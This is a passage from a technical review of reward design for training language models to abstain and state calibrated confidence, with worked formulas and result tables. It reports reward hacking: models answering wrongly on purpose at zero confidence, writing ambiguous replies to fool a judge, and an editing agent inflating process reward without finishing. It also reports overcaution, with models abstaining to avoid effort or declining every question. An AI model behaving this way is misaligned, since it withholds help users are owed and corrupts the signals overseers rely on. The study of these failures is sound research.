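Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trace this kind of collapse to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, where a wrong answer earns −L and an abstention earns 0, the mean reward is −0.75L and the standard deviation is 0.433L. Each abstention therefore gets an advantage of 0.75L/0.433L = +1.73. L cancels, as small weights do in any all-wrong group. The size of L matters again once the group contains a right answer.

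| Threshold (penalty) | Six wrong, two abstaining: advantage of abstaining | One right, five wrong, two abstaining: advantage of abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (1/9) | +1.73 | −0.15 |
| 0.5 (1) | +1.73 | +0.71 |
| 0.9 (9) | +1.73 | +1.21 |

Abstaining gets a positive advantage whenever the share of right answers among the group's attempts is below t. In the last column that share is one in six, so the advantage is positive at t = 0.5 but not at t = 0.1. Wei and colleagues say that any group with a right answer discourages abstention, but with their reward this is true only if right answers outnumber wrong ones.

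If a model can't answer a question, training should push it towards abstaining. But a small group often contains no right answer by chance, and GRPO gives those groups full weight however small the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose the confidence threshold for answering, t, is 0.1 and the model is right 20% of the time, so it should answer. In groups with six attempts and two abstentions, all six attempts fail 26% of the time. Averaged over all outcomes, abstaining gets an advantage of +0.22, so training pushes the model towards abstaining when it should answer. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average advantage is −0.08, which correctly discourages abstaining.

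KARL trained Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. Early in training, among the groups that affect abstention, the most common kind contained only wrong answers and abstentions. With TruthRL's rewards and the smallest batch size, 64 prompts, the model soon abstained on everything. Larger batches prevented total collapse, but the model still lost accuracy early on.

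### KARL's remedy

KARL replaces fixed rewards for wrong answers and abstentions with a rule that depends on the group of rollouts. If at least one rollout in the group is right, right answers get 1 and everything else, including abstentions, gets −1. If none is right, abstentions get 1 and wrong answers get −1. For the first half of training, half of the data uses a plain 0/1 reward instead, which has no effect on groups without a right answer. The second half uses the new rule for all the data.

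| Training, Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions | Right | Abstaining | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| 0/1 reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Three-way reward (1, 0, −1) | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL's rule throughout | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

On its own, the new rule does little better than the three-way reward, as expected, since both produce exactly the same advantages in a group of wrong answers and abstentions. The improvement comes from the first stage, which lets the model get better at answering before abstention becomes its usual response. But the 0/1 reward can't be used on all the data. When it was, the model stopped abstaining during the first stage and never started again, because there were no abstentions left to reward.

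KARL still beats the three-way reward in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark when the score is right answers minus wrong answers. But this advantage depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 9 instead of 1, the three-way reward would beat KARL on three of Llama's four benchmarks and tie on the fourth.

With KARL, the designer also cannot choose t. If the other seven rollouts in a group of eight all answer, abstaining has the higher expected reward only when (1 − p)⁷ is greater than p, so p must be below about 20%. The cutoff is about 32% in a group of four and about 13% in a group of 16. As expected, abstention rose to 56.8% with groups of four, though groups of 16 gave about the same result as groups of eight. KARL therefore suits uses where fairly speculative answers are welcome. For a use that needs 90% reliability, the designer would have to add an explicit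 penalty.

### Choosing the threshold for a use

The threshold should come from the costs of each outcome to the user. Let B be the benefit of a right answer, H the harm of a wrong one and C the cost of an abstention. Answering is better when p is above

t = (H − C)/(H + B)

Suppose a right answer saves a support worker 10 minutes, a wrong one wastes 60, and an abstention takes 5 because the worker has to ask a colleague. Then the confidence threshold t is 55/70, or 0.79, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 3.7. If asking the colleague took 30 minutes, t would fall to 0.43. An abstention also does less harm if a second model can take over. Mohamadi and colleagues passed each declined MATH problem to a model trained with a lower penalty, and repeated this until the penalty reached zero. This method solved 90.0% of the problems with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem, close to the 91.1%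 from a vote over 16 samples.

One model rarely fits every use, because some errors do more harm than others. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a made-up acronym does much less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift. Mohamadi and colleagues found that varying the penalty during training and stating it in the prompt was a poor way to adapt one model to different uses. Changing the stated penalty from 0 to 10 changed abstention by only 8 points, while separately trained models differed by 34 points. Averaging the reward over many thresholds instead produces a reward for stated confidence, which the next section covers.

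The verifier also limits how high t can go. With a false-positive rate FP and a false-negative rate FN, answering pays only if the true chance of being right is above

(t − FP)/(1 − FP − FN)

If the judge accepts 10% of wrong answers (FP = 0.1) and rejects 20% of correct ones (FN = 0.2), a confidence threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.57 in practice. A threshold of 0.9 becomes 1.14, which no model can reach. Even a perfect model would have only 80% of its answers accepted, so it would do best never to answer. This may be what happened when Wei and colleagues replaced their judge model with a rule-based checker. The trained model got 3.6% of questions wrong and essentially none right, and abstained on the rest.

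### Questions the model could learn, and abstention as a refuge

Under a three-way reward, whether answering or abstaining earns more on average depends on the model's present ability, which training is meant to improve. Labelling questions in advance doesn't solve this problem. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and rewarded abstention on the questions the model never got right. The model's score on CRAG fell from 37.2 to 32.7, which they attribute to the labels going out of date as the model learned. There is better evidence for training for correctness first, as KARL does, provided that the model still abstains on some questions after that stage.

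Training can also reward abstentions only if the model sometimes abstains. On open-ended mathematics, Jha and colleagues' Granite model abstained on 0.03% of problems, so only about one in 400 groups of eight answers would contain an abstention, and reinforcement learning produced none. They then tried training the model, before reinforcement learning, on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". Abstention rose to 39%, mostly at the expense of right answers, which fell to 35% from 66% with reinforcement learning alone, while wrong answers fell from 34% to 26%. Using "I don't know" only for questions the model had got wrong did no better, perhaps because the model was already abstaining about 60% of the time before reinforcement learning began. The training questions also need to vary in difficulty. When Llama was trained with KARL on questions it already got right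 about 90% of the time, it abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong.

The opposite danger is that a model learns to abstain to avoid hard work. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 abstentions on logic puzzles and found that the model cited time or effort in 59% of them and described reasoning that had reached a dead end in only 14%. On two of the puzzles, the model trained without a penalty was right more than 85% of the time, while the one trained with a penalty of 10 always abstained. Abstention can also spread to other tasks. In KARL's comparison, training Llama with the three-way reward on factual questions raised its abstention rate on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, from 2% to 28% and cut its right answers from 64% to 53%.

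A designer can check whether a model abstains too much by making it answer a sample of the questions it declined, or by giving them to a model trained without a penalty. If more than a share t of the answers are right, the first model declines too often. A few easy questions among many hard ones may barely change the average, so it helps to split the sample by difficulty.

Models can also avoid the penalty for wrong answers by exploiting how the reward sorts responses. If a malformed or unfinished response earned 0, like an abstention, the model could avoid the penalty by never finishing, so Reinforced Hesitation penalizes such responses more than wrong answers. When a judge model alone sorted responses into right, wrong and abstaining, Gao and colleagues found that KARL's models learned to write ambiguous responses, which the judge counted as right if they contained the answer and as abstentions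 if they didn't. They now use a fixed rule to detect phrases such as "I don't know" and send only the remaining responses to the judge.

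## Rewarding stated confidence without rewarding wrong answers

A three-way reward builds a single threshold into the model, and that threshold suits only one balance of harms. If the model instead states the probability that its answer is right, each user can decide how high that probability must be before acting on the answer. A reward for accurate probabilities can't be limited to correct answers, because it has to penalize wrong answers stated with high confidence. But when wrong answers can also earn reward, a badly chosen reward can score a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence higher than an honest attempt.

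### Proper scoring rules

Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, let q be the stated confidence, and let p be the true chance of being right. A scoring rule is a penalty that depends on q and c. It is *proper* if its average is lowest when q equals p. The two most common proper rules are

- the Brier score: (q − c)²
- log loss: −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one

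The average Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Suppose a model states confidence q in an answer that has probability p of being right, and its penalty is the squared difference between q and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The average penalty is then (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p. A model that is right 60% of the time has an average penalty of 0.24 if its stated confidence is 0.6 and 0.33 if it is 0.9.

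Expected log loss is also lowest when a model states its actual confidence, but log loss has no upper limit. A wrong answer stated with 0.99 confidence gets a loss of 4.6, and one stated with 0.9999 gets 9.2, while the Brier score never exceeds 1.

Some penalties that look reasonable are not proper, meaning that a model can lower its average penalty by misstating its confidence. One example is the absolute difference between the stated confidence q and the correctness c, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability p, this penalty averages p + (1 − 2p)q, which falls as q rises whenever p is above 0.5. A model that is right 60% of the time therefore minimizes its average penalty by claiming certainty.

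### RLCR

Damani and colleagues combine the Brier score with the usual correctness reward in a method called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR):

reward = c − (q − c)²

| Answer | Confidence 0.9 | Confidence 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 | 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 |
| Wrong | 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 | 0 − 0.04 = −0.04 |

A wrong answer never earns more than 0, and a right one never earns less. The average reward is p minus the average Brier score:

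p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

Suppose a model states a confidence q in its answer and earns a reward of 2q − q² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is 2pq − q², which is highest at q = p, where it equals p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model states a confidence of 0.6, and 0.27 if it states 0.9. An answer with a 70% chance earns 0.49 on average if the model states 0.7.

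Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train the same Qwen model on the same HotpotQA questions as in their 0/1 run. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and its confidence. For comparison, they trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers of a model trained with a 0/1 reward. The last three columns are averages over six datasets that neither model had trained on.

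| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 0/1 reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The accuracy gap on HotpotQA is small enough to be due to chance. The rise in AUROC matters as much as the fall in calibration error, because it means RLCR did more than lower every confidence by the same amount.

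Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the 0/1 model for the same written analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113.

The gains varied between models. On HotpotQA, RLCR cut OLMo-2-7B's ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 but Qwen3-8B's only from 0.36 to 0.23. On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR's average ECE was still high, at 0.21. On those tasks, the RLCR model often gave several incompatible answers to one question with confidences that added up to more than 1.

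### When a deliberate mistake earns more

RLCR's guarantee depends on the balance between its two terms. Damani and colleagues started with a model that could already answer the questions and trained it on the Brier score alone. Accuracy fell to zero because the model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which is perfectly calibrated.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this *confidence reward hacking*: the model answers wrongly on purpose so that its low confidence will be accurate. It can happen even with a correctness reward. If the Brier score has weight k, the best average reward at a chance p is

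p − kp(1 − p) = p(1 − k + kp)

With k = 2 this becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. A wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0, which is more than an honest attempt earns on average when the model would probably get the question wrong. For any k above 1, the break-even value of p is 1 − 1/k.

| Chance of being right | Brier, k = 1 | Brier, k = 2 | Log loss, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
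| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Deliberately wrong, confidence 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With log loss at full weight, an honest attempt pays only above a chance of about 65%.

Tan and colleagues used these rewards to train Qwen2.5-3B on two mathematics datasets and on HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed. Each cell gives percent accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions.

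| Reward | HotpotQA | DeepMath | BigMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 | 62.7 / 42.5 / 21.0 | 53.1 / 39.4 / 41.9 | 95.4 / 75.5 / 32.3 |
| Brier, k = 1 | 63.2 / 41.8 / 20.3 | 51.1 / 38.0 / 39.8 | 95.3 / 74.8 / 31.2 |
| Brier, k = 2 | 53.0 / 23.2 / 9.6 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 95.3 / 75.2 / 31.9 |
| Log loss, weight 1 | 20.2 / 6.2 / 2.0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 93.9 / 69.8 / 27.5 |

On HotpotQA, doubling the Brier weight reduced the number of correct answers by about 16% on easy questions and 53% on hard ones, as one would expect if the model gives up where it is least likely to succeed. Some of its responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is an abstention. With k = 2, the designer has therefore unintentionally set an effective abstention threshold of 50%.

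The DeepMath result is worse than an unintended threshold because the model gave up on every problem, including easy ones it could have learned to solve more than half the time. As in the runs that ended in total abstention, it then had no right answers to learn from.

On BigMath, by contrast, a weight of 2 did almost no harm, even on hard problems that the model solved only a third of the time. The formula shows when giving up would get a higher reward, but not whether the model will learn to give up. Damani and colleagues had similarly mixed results with log loss. On an artificial task of guessing the next draw from an unknown distribution, the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time. On HotpotQA, it kept trying to answer and had an accuracy of 59.5%.

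### Conditions for a safe reward

Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer at confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues prove that honesty and effort never lower the average reward if, and only if, three conditions hold:

1. q × f′(q) + (1 − q) × g′(q) = 0 at every q, where the dashes mark rates of change.
2. As q rises, f never falls and g never rises.
3. At the lowest confidence allowed, f is at least as large as g.

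The first two conditions make honest confidence the best choice. If an answer has probability q of being right, stating a confidence slightly above or below q does not increase the average reward.

The third condition preserves the incentive to find better answers. Under the first condition, the best average reward rises with p at a rate of f(p) − g(p), so a better answer increases that reward as long as a right answer is rewarded more than a wrong one at the same confidence. The second condition makes this gap smallest at the lowest confidence, so a designer needs to check it only there. For a Brier score with weight k, the gap at zero confidence is 1 − k, so k must not exceed 1.

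For log loss with weight k, the difference in reward between a correct and a wrong answer at the same confidence q is 1 + k × ln(q/(1 − q)). This falls without limit as q approaches zero, so no weight guarantees the correct answer a higher reward unless the designer restricts the range of confidence. At full weight (k = 1), the lowest allowed confidence would have to be about 0.27. Tan and colleagues used a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, which is safe down to a confidence of 1/203. Accuracy stayed close to that achieved with the 0/1 reward.

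They also prove that every reward meeting these conditions is an average of three-way rewards over many thresholds, plus constants that never favour wrong answers. Stating a confidence of q amounts to answering at every threshold t below q and abstaining at every threshold above. A right answer therefore receives the total weight of the thresholds below q, and a wrong answer incurs the penalty t/(1 − t) at each of them.

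Weighting the reward at each threshold t by 2(1 − t) and adding up the results gives RLCR's reward, which is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. Thresholds below 0.5 carry three quarters of the weight, so RLCR mostly suits users who would accept fairly speculative answers.

A designer who cares more about high thresholds can give them more weight. With equal weights, a right answer scores q and a wrong one scores q + ln(1 − q), so a wrong answer at 0.99 confidence scores −3.6 instead of −0.98. This reward penalizes overconfidence more than an equal amount of underconfidence. In most of Tan and colleagues' runs, rewards closer to this end of the range produced less overconfident models.

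### How normalization distorts honest confidence

A proper scoring rule can still produce overconfidence if the training algorithm changes the rewards. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that GRPO does this when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. They study forecasts of partly random events, where every rollout in a group is scored against the same outcome.

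Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, three rollouts forecast probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the reward is the negative Brier score. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.16, −0.09 and −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.049. If it doesn't, they are −0.36, −0.49 and −0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.114. The table shows each forecast's advantage averaged over the two outcomes.

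| Forecast | Subtracting the mean only | Also dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.003 | −0.54 |
| 0.7 | +0.007 | +0.11 |
| 0.8 | −0.003 | +0.43 |

The division makes training favour a forecast of 0.8 over the honest forecast, which it would otherwise favour. The overconfident forecast incurs a large penalty when the event does not happen, but the rewards also vary most in that case, so the division shrinks the penalty. The imbalance grows as forecasts rise. When the forecasts in a group are close together, the update pushes them towards 1 whenever the event is more likely than not.

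In Bereket and Leskovec's simulation, which used log loss, GRPO gave the highest available probability to every event with a chance above 50% and the lowest to every event below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation of rewards. They then used results from real experiments to train Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was nearly the same either way, so a designer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

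In question answering, one group can contain both right and wrong answers, which makes the algebra more complicated. But groups whose answers are all right or all wrong behave just like these forecasts. Damani et al. and Tan et al. both dropped the division in their runs.

The distortion doesn't have to be overconfidence when there are more than two outcomes. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, train a model to search the news and forecast events at several dates before the result is known. They show that in large groups the division replaces the true probability of each outcome with a target proportional to

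true probability / standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome occurs

For example, three outcomes might have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the standard deviations are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the target becomes 56%, 33% and 11%, which is too sharp. If they are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the target becomes 33%, 40% and 27%, which is flatter and makes the second outcome the most likely. The target changes during training because the standard deviations depend on the model's current forecasts.

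Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, with and without the division. In practice, the division again led to overconfidence. Under both Brier and log rewards, it sharpened the forecasts too much, which made them steadily worse on both scores, while the share of correct top choices hardly changed.

### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Damani and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy from adding a Brier score to the reward. Ma and colleagues dispute that this holds in general, and argue that a joint reward sets accuracy against calibration. Their alternative, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), gives separate rewards to separate parts of the response. The tokens of the reasoning and answer get an advantage based only on correctness. The tokens that state the confidence get an advantage based only on

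−|q − target|, where target = λ × (group's accuracy) + (1 − λ) × c

They compared the methods on Qwen3-8B, asking every model to state its confidence.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of five benchmarks | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 88.0% | 40.0% | 28.3% | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 90.2% | 32.8% | 24.1% | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 90.2% | 41.6% | 28.3% | 60.8% | 0.128 |

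GRPO's average was 60.4% when the model didn't have to state a confidence, so DCPO roughly matches GRPO at its best. RLCR's losses are on the AIME competitions, which have only 30 problems a year, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Programming still showed the same pattern. RLCR scored 26.7% to GRPO's 32.0% on the difficult LiveCodeBench v5, but came within 1.3 points of GRPO on the much easier HumanEval+.

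Ma and colleagues' proof of a conflict between accuracy and calibration assumes an overconfident model that is more confident in its right responses than in its wrong ones. Making right responses more likely then raises average confidence, while the calibration term lowers it. But the proof treats accuracy as a fixed target, when accuracy is rising too. If right responses average a confidence of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.90, shifting 10 percentage points of probability from wrong responses to right ones raises accuracy by 10 points and average confidence by only 0.5. Overconfidence shrinks by 9.5 points, so the two aims don't conflict in the way the proof suggests.

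A more likely explanation for the pattern is that RLCR gives the model less incentive to improve on hard questions. At a stated confidence of q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one. This difference is 1.8 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.2 at 0.1, whereas with a 0/1 reward it is always 1. If a model's stated confidence matches its chance of success, raising that chance from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to its average reward under RLCR and 0.1 under a 0/1 reward.

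Tan and colleagues' results give this some support. With a Brier weight of 1, accuracy on hard questions was one to two points lower than with the 0/1 reward on both mathematics datasets. The reward with equal threshold weights has an incentive at low confidence only about half as strong as RLCR's, and it cut accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%, although it meets all the conditions for safety. It did little harm on BigMath, so the weaker incentive can't be the only cause.

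The training algorithm may also have contributed. Ma and colleagues found that RLCR pushed stated confidence to extreme values, while the model in Damani and colleagues' runs used the whole range. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards would push confidence toward the extremes, if Ma and colleagues kept that step in their comparison.

When the rewards are separate, the model can't gain from a deliberate mistake, because the confidence reward is never applied to the answer tokens. Ma and colleagues' best evidence for separation is an ablation in which merging the two rewards again lowered average accuracy from 60.8% to 57.3% and raised ECE from 0.128 to 0.258.

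Damani and colleagues also tested a form of separation but got the opposite result. They took a model already trained for correctness and applied a Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence. Accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 62.0%, but AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. This doesn't refute DCPO, because DCPO trains both the answer and the confidence from the start.

DCPO's confidence reward can favor overconfidence because it uses the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the group's accuracy is 60%. The target is then 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. If the model can't tell which it has, it earns the most reward on average by stating 0.8, the target for the more likely case, even though its chance of being right is 0.6. Using only the group's accuracy as the target avoids this,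 but gives right and wrong answers to a question the same target. In Ma and colleagues' tests, that version had an ECE of 0.209. A cleaner test of separation would keep the Brier score and change only which tokens receive it.

### Adding confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, keep the joint reward but ask the model for a further number, r, its confidence that its reasoning is sound. The reward is

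- right answer: 1 − (1 − q)² − λ₁(q − r)²
- wrong answer: −q² − λ₂r²

The extra terms penalize a right answer when q and r disagree, and a wrong answer when r is high. They also lower the best stated confidence. If both weights equal λ, the model does best to state

q = p / (1 + λp(1 − p))

With λ = 0.5 and a 50% chance of being right, that is 0.44 instead of 0.5. The best average reward still rises with p, so a model can't increase its average reward by making deliberate mistakes.

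After training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 56.9% on mathematics benchmarks with a 0/1 reward, 54.8% with RLCR and 56.5% with RL-ARC. For a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the corresponding averages were 59.5%, 52.1% and 56.7%. RLCR's seven-point loss on the Llama model is further evidence that a joint reward can lower benchmark scores, and RL-ARC recovered more than half of that loss.

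On other subjects, Qwen2.5-7B's ECE was 0.16 with RL-ARC and 0.20 with RLCR, but its AUROC was 0.54 with both. The improvement in ECE may come mostly from lower confidence overall, which lowers an overconfident model's ECE without helping users tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The ablation is consistent with this, since the penalty on wrong answers produced all of the gain in ECE. With Qwen3-8B, however, AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69.

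### Weighting correctness by token probability

*CONFCLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses token probability in place of stated confidence. The confidence score s is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its response. The reward is s for a right answer and −s for a wrong one, so the most confident errors receive the largest penalties.

A reward of +s for a right answer and −s for a wrong one, where s is the stated confidence, is not a proper scoring rule. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is s(2p − 1), which favours the highest possible s when p is above 0.5 and the lowest when it is below. Group normalization makes the second case dangerous because wrong answers with low confidence can get a positive advantage. Suppose a group has one right answer with s = 0.9, three wrong ones with s = 0.9 and three wrong ones with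 s = 0.2. The mean reward is −0.34, so the wrong answers with s = 0.2, which score −0.2, are above average and each get an advantage of +0.24 after dividing by the group's standard deviation.

Without a safeguard, training collapsed. The model soon produced only wrong answers, with values of s several orders of magnitude lower than normal. ConfClip therefore treats any s below 0.8 as 0.8. In the example, the unconfident errors then receive a reward of −0.8 and an advantage of −0.33. Lowering s below 0.8 does not increase the reward, even in a group where every answer is wrong.

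With the limit, accuracy on MATH rose modestly over GRPO, from 63.1% to 64.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 71.5% to 72.4% for the 7B version. The experiments did not measure calibration. A model can also raise s by writing in a more predictable style, because s reflects how predictable the wording is.

### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

A proof has no short final answer to compare with a reference, so a model's assessment of its own proof is especially useful. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that their proof-writing model tended to declare its proofs correct even when a separate verifier model easily found flaws. They therefore had the model follow each proof with an analysis and a score for its own work, and trained it with the reward

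R = format × (0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m)

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, which is 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for a fatally flawed one, and s′ is the model's own score. The last factor, m, is a rating of whether the problems described in the analysis are real and justify the score. Shao and colleagues first introduced this check for the verifier, which could otherwise earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for invented reasons.

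With valid formatting and a sound analysis, the main cases are:

| Proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 |
| Complete | 0 | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | 1 | 0 |

Unlike RLCR, this reward gives credit for a failed answer if the model rates it as failed. A model could get 0.24 every time by writing a hopeless proof and rating it 0. A serious attempt that has a chance p of being complete, and is otherwise fatally flawed, has a higher average reward. If the model predicts failure and rates the attempt 0, the average is 0.76p + 0.24(1 − p), or 0.24 + 0.52p. The incentive would reverse if self-assessment carried more than half the total weight.

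The margin is thinner if subtle errors are harder to describe than blatant ones. If the model gets only half the credit for its analysis when a serious attempt fails, a hopeless proof that accurately admits its errors earns more than a serious attempt whenever p is below about 19%. Because the reward uses an absolute difference, it also teaches the model to give the more likely verdict rather than a probability. A model with a 60% chance of having a complete proof maximizes its expected reward by scoring it 1.

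The trained model's scores of its own proofs were informative. On problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Shao and colleagues generated 32 proofs for each problem and picked the one the model scored highest. The verifier rated these picks well above the average proof. The experiments don't include a run without the self-assessment term, so they can't show how much of the model's ability to judge its proofs came from the reward.

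## Setting the weights and changing them during training

Most of the rewards described so far keep the same weights throughout training. A designer can also change them as the model learns, for example by rewarding tidy layout at first and dropping that reward later. Such a schedule can rescue a training run, but it can also have no effect, because lowering a reward's weight doesn't always reduce its influence on the model.

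### Bounding a fixed weight

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and each shaping term has a score between 0 and 1. If the shaping terms are all bonuses and their weights add up to W, the best possible wrong answer scores W and the worst possible right answer scores 1, so every right answer outranks every wrong one as long as W is below 1. The same limit applies when some terms are penalties, with the maximum size of each penalty counted towards W. For example, with bonuses of up to 0.4 and penalties of up to 0.3, W is 0.7, the best wrong answer scores 0.4, and the worst right answer scores 0.7.

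This bound protects only the ranking of finished responses, not the training updates. In a group with no right answer, group normalization can cancel the weights of the shaping terms, and the Dark Room runs collapsed although they met the bound easily. The bound also doesn't stop average reward from rising while accuracy falls. If W is 0.4, a model that goes from no bonuses to full bonuses while its accuracy falls from 60% to 30% raises its average reward from 0.6 to 0.7. It is better to set W to the largest drop in accuracy one would accept in exchange for perfect shaping scores. At W = 0.05, the model can't raise its average reward if its accuracy falls by more than five percentage points.

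### Decay schedules

*Guide, Then Let Go* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three usual ways to reduce a weight. Let w be the starting weight, t the current update number, and N the update by which the decay ends.

- linear: w × (1 − t/N)
- cosine: w × ½ × (1 + cos(πt/N))
- step: w up to update N

After update N, all three weights are zero. The table shows the weights in a run of 100 updates with w = 1 and N = 80.

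| Schedule | Update 20 | Update 60 | Update 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Cosine | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Step | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Linear and cosine decay apply about the same total weight over the run, while step decay applies twice as much.

### Guidance early, then none

A model that almost never succeeds learns little from a correctness reward. Extra guidance can lead it to its first successes, after which the correctness reward can take over. If the guidance continues, it may keep the model from performing as well as it otherwise could.

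Huang and colleagues tested this with a teacher model instead of a shaping reward. They first trained a small teacher on the task. While training a larger student, they added a loss term that pulled the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's. In 15-step trials, the added term helped when the teacher performed much better than the student and did harm once the student had surpassed the teacher.

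Their method, Gap-Adaptive Teacher Scheduling (GATS), ties the teacher's weight to this gap:

weight = 1 − (student's recent success rate / teacher's success rate)

If the teacher succeeds 60% of the time and the student 15%, the weight is 0.75. Once the student catches up, GATS removes the teacher permanently. The table gives average success on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld (a simulation of school science experiments) for a 7-billion-parameter student with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. Each run had 150 updates.

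| Teacher's weight | Average success |
|---|---|
| Zero (GRPO alone) | 54.1% |
| Constant | 45.0% |
| Step, N = 80 | 57.2% |
| Cosine, N = 80 | 62.2% |
| Linear, N = 80 | 63.5% |
| Linear, N = 40 | 59.6% |
| Linear, N = 20 | 68.3% |
| GATS | 69.7% |

Every schedule that withdrew the teacher beat both GRPO alone and a constant weight, which is good evidence for withdrawing it. The evidence for a particular shape or length of schedule is weaker. Linear decay did worse with N = 40 than with either 20 or 60 (63.3%), mostly because of one low ScienceWorld score that looks like ordinary variation between runs. GATS's small lead over the best linear schedule is therefore weak evidence that it is better, but GATS reached that level without a search for the right N.

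GATS gives its term the most weight when the student fails most often. This is reasonable for a teacher that has some information about the task, but it would be a bad rule for an ungated consistency term, which would get full weight when the model got everything wrong.

### A process reward that stopped an agent from finishing

The best example of a shaping reward that helps early and harms later comes from video editing. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates to edit film trailers. The agent's work ranged from choosing shots to Fine Cut, where it adds sound and transitions and renders the result. A judge model scored each turn +1 for verified progress, 0 for routine work and −1 for an error. Zhao and colleagues normalized these scores across the rollouts for a task, multiplied them by a weight and added them to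 the ordinary advantage from the finished edit.

In one run the weight stayed at 0.5. In another it was 0.5 up to update 20 and then followed a cubic curve,

0.5 × (1 − (t − 20)/10)³

which gives 0.0625 at update 25 and zero at update 30.

| Training | Choosing shots | Fine Cut | All tasks | Rollouts truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.821 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
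| Process weight fixed at 0.5 | 0.482 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Process weight decayed to zero | 0.804 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the agent averaged 166 tool calls per rollout, compared with 52 under the outcome reward alone. It kept inspecting footage until it ran out of turns or space, often without delivering an edit. After update 30, the process reward continued to rise while the outcome reward fell.

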